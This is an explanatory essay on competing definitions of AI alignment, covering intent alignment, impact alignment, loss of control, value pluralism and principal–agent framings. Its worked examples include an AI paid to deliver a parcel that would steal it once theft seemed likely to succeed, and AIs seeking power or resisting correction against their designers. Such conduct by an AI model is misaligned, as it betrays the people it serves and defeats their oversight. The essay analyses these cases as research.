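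Agreement is useful to H if two more conditions hold. Suppose H's estimate of each road's value is within η of the truth, A's estimates are within ε of H's, and A takes the road with its highest estimate. Each of A's estimates is then within η + ε of the truth. A could overrate the road it takes by that much and underrate the best road by the same amount, so

H's loss ≤ 2(η + ε).

If η is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, H loses at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A successful conversation guarantees only that ε is small. Measuring η requires comparing H's estimates with what happens on the roads, and checking whether A acts on its estimates requires watching which road it takes.

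## Why do many researchers define alignment more loosely?

A machine can correctly estimate the value of every option and still not try to take the one H would choose. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining alignment by intent alone, so that A is aligned with H if A is trying to do what H wants it to do.

### Trying to help

Christiano's definition doesn't require A to be knowledgeable or capable. Suppose A thinks H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it is trying to get whatever H wants and is only wrong about what that is. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* reading, A would have to aim at what H actually wants, so it would not be aligned if it aimed at apples. Christiano allows an aligned A to misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build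 an unaligned machine while trying to build an aligned one.

He kept the definition narrow because he thought other tasks, such as working out what people want, were less urgent and would probably require quite different techniques. The researcher Rohin Shah liked this split between motivation and competence. A machine that tries to help will make mistakes, but he thinks it is much less likely to cause human extinction.

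Wei Dai objected that Christiano's definition treats some urgent problems as mere problems of competence. For example, a well-meaning machine might give people power so quickly that their moral judgement can't keep up, or persuade them with wrong philosophical arguments. Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest which research matters most, but he still wanted a separate name for the problem of motivation.

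Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise. What a machine is "trying" to do need not be what its training rewarded, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making that their aim. He finds "what H wants" even harder to pin down. He expects that a more exact concept lies behind the loose one, but thinks it may not become clear until researchers have made significant progress. On this view, it makes little sense to demand an exact definition at the start of the research.

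### Intent and impact

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Evan Hubinger separates what an agent's objective would lead to from what the agent does.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no action that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The best policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned |
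| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on that objective, even in situations unlike its training |

Hubinger holds that intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment. His definition of "intent alignment" differs slightly from Christiano's because it leaves out what H wants. A machine whose objective is to do nothing, and which does nothing, meets all three conditions unless people count idleness as a bad action.

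The implication also depends on what "performs well" means. Suppose A's objective gives 1 point for each parcel delivered on time and takes away 50 for each pedestrian A hits. With 1,000 parcels, the best policy hits nobody and scores 1,000, so A is intent aligned. A policy that delivers every parcel on time but hits one pedestrian scores 950. If 95% of the maximum counts as performing well, A can perform well without being impact aligned.

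A reviewer of Hubinger's definitions raised a similar case, an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous machine. It is unclear in what sense this researcher lacks capability robustness. The reviewer also wanted mathematical notation and at least a toy model, adding that some people find a text hard to follow without mathematics.

Readers found other gaps. Hubinger once defined intent alignment and outer alignment, a property of the objective function used in training, in terms of each other. After a reader pointed out that this was circular, he redefined intent alignment in terms of optimal policies. An objective function is still outer aligned only if every model that performs perfectly on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned. But a model could perform perfectly by memorising the right answer to every input it ever receives. If such a model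 is not intent aligned, no objective function can be outer aligned.

### Service for payment

Christiano's definition doesn't specify why A is trying to do what H wants. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, distinguishes an A that shares H's values from one that serves H in exchange for something else. His example is a machine that wants only paperclips. A person could hire it, and it could spend its wages on paperclips, leaving both better off.

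The two kinds of machine can behave identically until circumstances change. Suppose A earns 10 for delivering a valuable parcel, measured in its own utility. If A steals the parcel instead, it gains 100 if the theft succeeds and loses 50 if it fails. With a probability p of success, theft is worth

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50.

An A that is paid delivers the parcel as long as p is below 0.4, while an A that shares H's values delivers it whatever p is, if those values rule out theft. Tests in a well-guarded depot, where p is 0.3, would not distinguish them because both would deliver the parcel.

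Barnett thinks the distinction affects how hard alignment is. Shared values might have to match almost perfectly, since a powerful machine could turn a small difference into a large loss. Trade requires only laws, property and agreements that benefit both sides. He argues that even very capable machines could get what they want by earning money rather than by force, since seizing power is risky and war wastes resources. They would also have a reason to protect weaker agents' property, because newer machines will one day make them obsolete too.

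This argument depends on the machines continuing to gain from the arrangement. Barnett acknowledges that people who expect machines to far surpass humans tend to doubt this, because such machines might no more need to trade with us than we need to trade with ants.

### Avoiding a loss of control

Another approach defines the outcome people want from AI without specifying the AI's motives. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from two goals. The first is safety, by which he means avoiding a "loss of control", where AIs that seek power against their designers' and users' intentions become the dominant actors on Earth. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

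| Outcome | Loss of control | Superintelligent agents exist | People can safely use their main abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | yes | yes or no | yes or no |
| Avoiding the problem | no | no | – |
| Handling the problem | no | yes | no |
| Solving the problem | no | yes | yes |

Carlsmith contrasts this with "complete alignment", in which the machine fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. The usual argument for requiring this is that a superintelligence will pursue its long-term goals without limit and resist correction, so any error in the goals would ruin the future. Carlsmith doesn't take this argument for granted. People might restrict what the machine can do, give it firm norms such as "don't lie", or keep the ability to shut it down. He still needs some machines to be motivated to help, because he wants them to help make the next generation safe.

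Carlsmith's standard is weaker than alignment with any particular H. If a doomsday cult builds a machine to destroy the world and it tries to do so, the machine hasn't "gone rogue" in his sense, because its makers intended this. A dictatorship could also gain safe access to superintelligence and use it badly. Carlsmith also worries about control itself, since some AIs may have interests that matter morally. His definition suits his question about humanity's transition to advanced AI, but it gives no way to compare the objectives of two agents.

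### Is there something there to define?

John Wentworth argued in 2025 that alignment is hard even to specify, because most problems make sense only if the world contains certain patterns. He imagines a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. If the hens peck one another in circles, no hen can be third, and the farmer's wish has no clear meaning. Likewise, "do what H prefers" has no clear meaning when H's preferences are circular.

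For alignment, the necessary patterns concern both machines and people. Wentworth treats something as having a goal if describing it as optimised for that goal gives a short account of it. He argues that a language model on its own cannot be aligned or misaligned. Its alignment depends on how someone connects it to the world, so the same model might be aligned in one product and not in another.

Wentworth's account of human values is more speculative. He suggests that the brain receives a stream of reward signals and explains them by assigning values to things in the world. H's values would then be distinct from what H says and chooses, and H could be wrong about them. If brains don't work roughly like this, Wentworth thinks "H's values", as he uses the phrase, may not refer to anything.

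In discussion with a reader, he gave up the claim that people's estimates of their own values directly drive their decisions, because people sometimes do things they know at the time go against their values. If that concession is right, even a perfect method of inferring objectives from choices would recover something other than values.

Wentworth doesn't conclude that people should stop talking about alignment until the science is complete. People understood pecking orders well enough for centuries before anyone measured them. One reader noted that this comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because farmers had plenty of hens to watch, while researchers have had little experience with the kind of machines Wentworth has in mind.

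### Which of H's wishes should count?

Even if H is one consistent person, A could align with several different things when H tells it, "Get this parcel there by five, whatever it takes." The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values.

| What A follows | What A might do |
|---|---|
| H's instructions | Speed through a street full of pedestrians |
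| H's intentions | Hurry, but obey the traffic laws, as H meant |
| H's preferences | Take the route that H's past choices favour |
| H's interests | Warn H that rushing could bring a fine H can't afford |
| Values | Give way to an ambulance and arrive late |

Researchers usually use inverse reinforcement learning to infer preferences, but a machine that matched H's preferences exactly could still act against H's interests or harm someone else. Because people disagree about values, Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than trying to find the one true morality and program it in.

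Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target. They argue that preferences don't capture the content of values, and that some values may be incommensurable, in which case no utility function can represent them. For example, H may have no common scale for comparing a driver's dignity with an hour saved. They propose that a machine should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. Someone still has to judge whether A's conduct meets the norms.

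### Norms measured against values

Norms can have formal definitions too. Carles Sierra and colleagues describe a society as a set of states and possible moves between them. A norm changes which moves are possible. For a given value, such as safety, a function scores each move from −1 to 1 by how much better or worse the new state is. The norm's alignment with the value is the average score over all moves on all paths the norm allows.

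Suppose a speed limit allows only two journeys of two moves each. The moves score 0.5 and 0.1 on one journey and 0.3 and −0.1 on the other, so the speed limit's alignment with safety is the average, 0.8/4 = 0.2. Nieves Montes and Sierra used related measures to search for the best settings of a norm, such as the tax rates that most promote equality in a simulated society. Fazl Barez and Philip Torr applied the idea to Markov decision processes to measure how well AI systems are aligned with human values.

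This approach specifies which value is being scored, and a single norm can score well on safety and badly on speed. But somebody has to supply the scores, and the average can be positive even when one outcome is disastrous. If 999 moves score 0.01 each and one fatal accident scores −1, the average is about 0.009.

### Agents without goals

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay on virtue ethics and AI, goes further than these proposals and denies that rational people have goals at all. It argues that people act well by taking part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, whose standards develop as people follow them. The mathematician Terry Tao, for example, holds that the best mathematics both meets standards such as elegance and leads to more good mathematics. The essay summarizes this as "promote x x-ingly", meaning that a person who cares about honesty, for instance,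 promotes it by honest means.

By contrast, a scientist who cares only about maximising how much truth people believe might spread it through propaganda, bribery or fraud. The essay therefore argues that there is a "type mismatch" between human flourishing and the utility functions that researchers try to give machines.

The essay does include a formal proposal, however. An agent committed to some quality x chooses the action a with the highest value of

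f(how x the action is) + g(how x the agent's later actions are expected to be),

where both functions have limits and g has the tighter one. Suppose an honest answer scores 9 on f and a lie scores 2, and g runs from 0 to 3. The lie can total at most 5, so the agent won't tell it however much honesty it would produce later. The agent would accept a slightly less honest answer, scoring 8, if this raised g from 1 to 2.5.

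An agent that follows this formula still maximises expected utility, but unlike most utility functions in alignment research, its utility function depends on how the agent acts as well as on what results. The essay is therefore a stronger objection to definitions that rank only outcomes than to utility functions in general. Its author would reply that totals such as "overall philosophical excellence" lose their meaning outside the practice. It seems pointless, for instance, to ask whether the universe should contain many separate copies of ancient Greek philosophy.

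The author acknowledges that whether such an agent would be safe is an open question. An AI devoted to doing mathematics mathematically might regard gathering computing power as part of doing mathematics. To address this, the author proposes training general virtues such as kindness into everything the machine does. A reader commenting on The Gradient's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue* objected that this imposes human norms on machines from outside, which is what the essay warns against doing to a practice.

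### Alignment within a group

Emmett Shear, co-founder of the start-up Softmax, rejects the assumption that one agent should set the standard for the other. In an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z (*Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*), he calls the usual approach of control and steering fatally flawed and argues for AI that cares about people and can refuse harmful requests. Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax* quotes him as saying that general principles govern alignment in any group of intelligent learners, including ant colonies, human teams and the cells of a body.

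His view still involves shared objectives. Softmax's *scaling alignment* describes all alignment between individuals as "a matter of shared fundamental goals". In what the company calls organic alignment, interdependent individuals adopt the flourishing of their group as a common goal. A is then no longer judged by H's objective, and could be well aligned with the group while refusing what H asks.

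Shear compares failures of organic alignment to cancer, in which a part grows at the expense of the whole, and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. In an exchange reproduced in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, he adds that a group also needs something like an immune system for when alignment breaks down. Readers of *Alignment first, intelligence later* raised a more basic worry, that machines might come to see humans as parasites on the group. The answer depends on how a group's flourishing is measured and who counts as a member, and Softmax's statement doesn't specify either.

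### Aligned with whom?

The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, calls alignment a "relational and evaluative judgment". He borrows the principal–agent framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. His account has three dimensions:

- Objectives: how well the machine's formal objective captures what the principal wants.
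- Information: how well the principal can observe and check the machine.
- Principals: whose interests count, including those of people who neither own nor use the machine.

Predictive policing illustrates all three. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the systems learn from arrest records, which partly measure where police have already patrolled. More patrols lead to more arrests, which then seem to justify more patrols. Such a system might satisfy a police department but fail the residents of heavily patrolled areas, who have the least chance to correct it.

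LaCroix concludes that, for sufficiently complex systems, the idea of being aligned for everyone and in every respect is incoherent. Alignment is a matter of being aligned enough for someone, with some trade-offs, and institutions have to keep negotiating it. Most two-agent definitions are compatible with this because they name an H and measure alignment relative to H. But a score computed for one H does not justify calling the machine aligned with humanity.

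He assumes that machines have no inherent values, only objective functions that people program. This premise is doubtful because, as the work on mesa-objectives showed, a trained machine may pursue something other than the function used to train it. A full account along his lines would have to distinguish a badly written objective from a well-written one that the machine failed to learn.

### What exact definitions add

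Some of these disagreements are about which problem "alignment" refers to. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates "aimability", getting AI to do what its maker or user intends, from "goalcraft", choosing goals that would lead to good outcomes. Peli Grietzer, writing for the AI Objectives Institute in 2024, lists six problems that people call alignment, including preventing takeover, making AI's reasoning intelligible, making it reliable at set tasks and teaching it a human utility function. He argues that learning a human utility function is neither clearly necessary nor clearly sufficient for a good future. Friends help one another without knowing each other's full life plans, and a machine could understand human values without caring about them.

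Formal definitions make hidden assumptions explicit, though they can't settle which problem matters most. One way to formalise Christiano's definition, "trying to do what H wants", is to require that A choose the action with the highest expected utility for H, according to A's own beliefs about H and the world. Suppose the right fruit is worth 10 to H, the wrong fruit is worth 0, and being asked a question annoys H, which subtracts 0.5. If A is 90% sure that H wants apples, buying them at once is worth 9 and asking first is worth 9.5, so A asks. If A is 97% sure, buying at once is worth 9.7, so A buys the apples without asking.

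This fits Christiano's remark that an aligned A should weigh how annoying a question would be. But the formula puts no limits on A's beliefs. An A that is certain H wants parcels to be lost would lose every parcel and still count as perfectly aligned. Ruling this out requires a condition on what A knows, which Christiano deliberately omitted. The verbal definition has the same consequence, but it is easier to overlook there.

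Exact definitions also make proofs possible, including proofs that something can't be done. Armstrong and Mindermann could show that behaviour alone doesn't reveal H's goals because they had defined a planner and a reward function. Exactness also carries a risk, because we learn little about H from a theorem about utility functions if H doesn't have one.

Researchers have taken up the formal proposals unevenly, and CIRL has one of the clearest followings. LaCroix cites it alongside the off-switch game, which models whether a machine will let a person turn it off, and assistance games, which extend CIRL to cases where each side sees only part of the situation. Reward distances have fewer successors, though DARD and STARC were both designed to improve on EPIC. Most of the visible response to Worley's statements and Kosoy's coefficient came from readers of the forums where they appeared.

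Grietzer associates the idea that safety depends on learning a human utility function with work at Berkeley in the late 2010s. By 2024, he thought the assumptions behind this idea had become less dominant in technical research, though they still influenced discussions of strategy. One reader suspected him of attacking a strawman.

AI developers mostly report how their models behave in tests. To calculate regret by H's standard from these results, someone would also need to know how bad each failure is for H and how often it would happen in real use.
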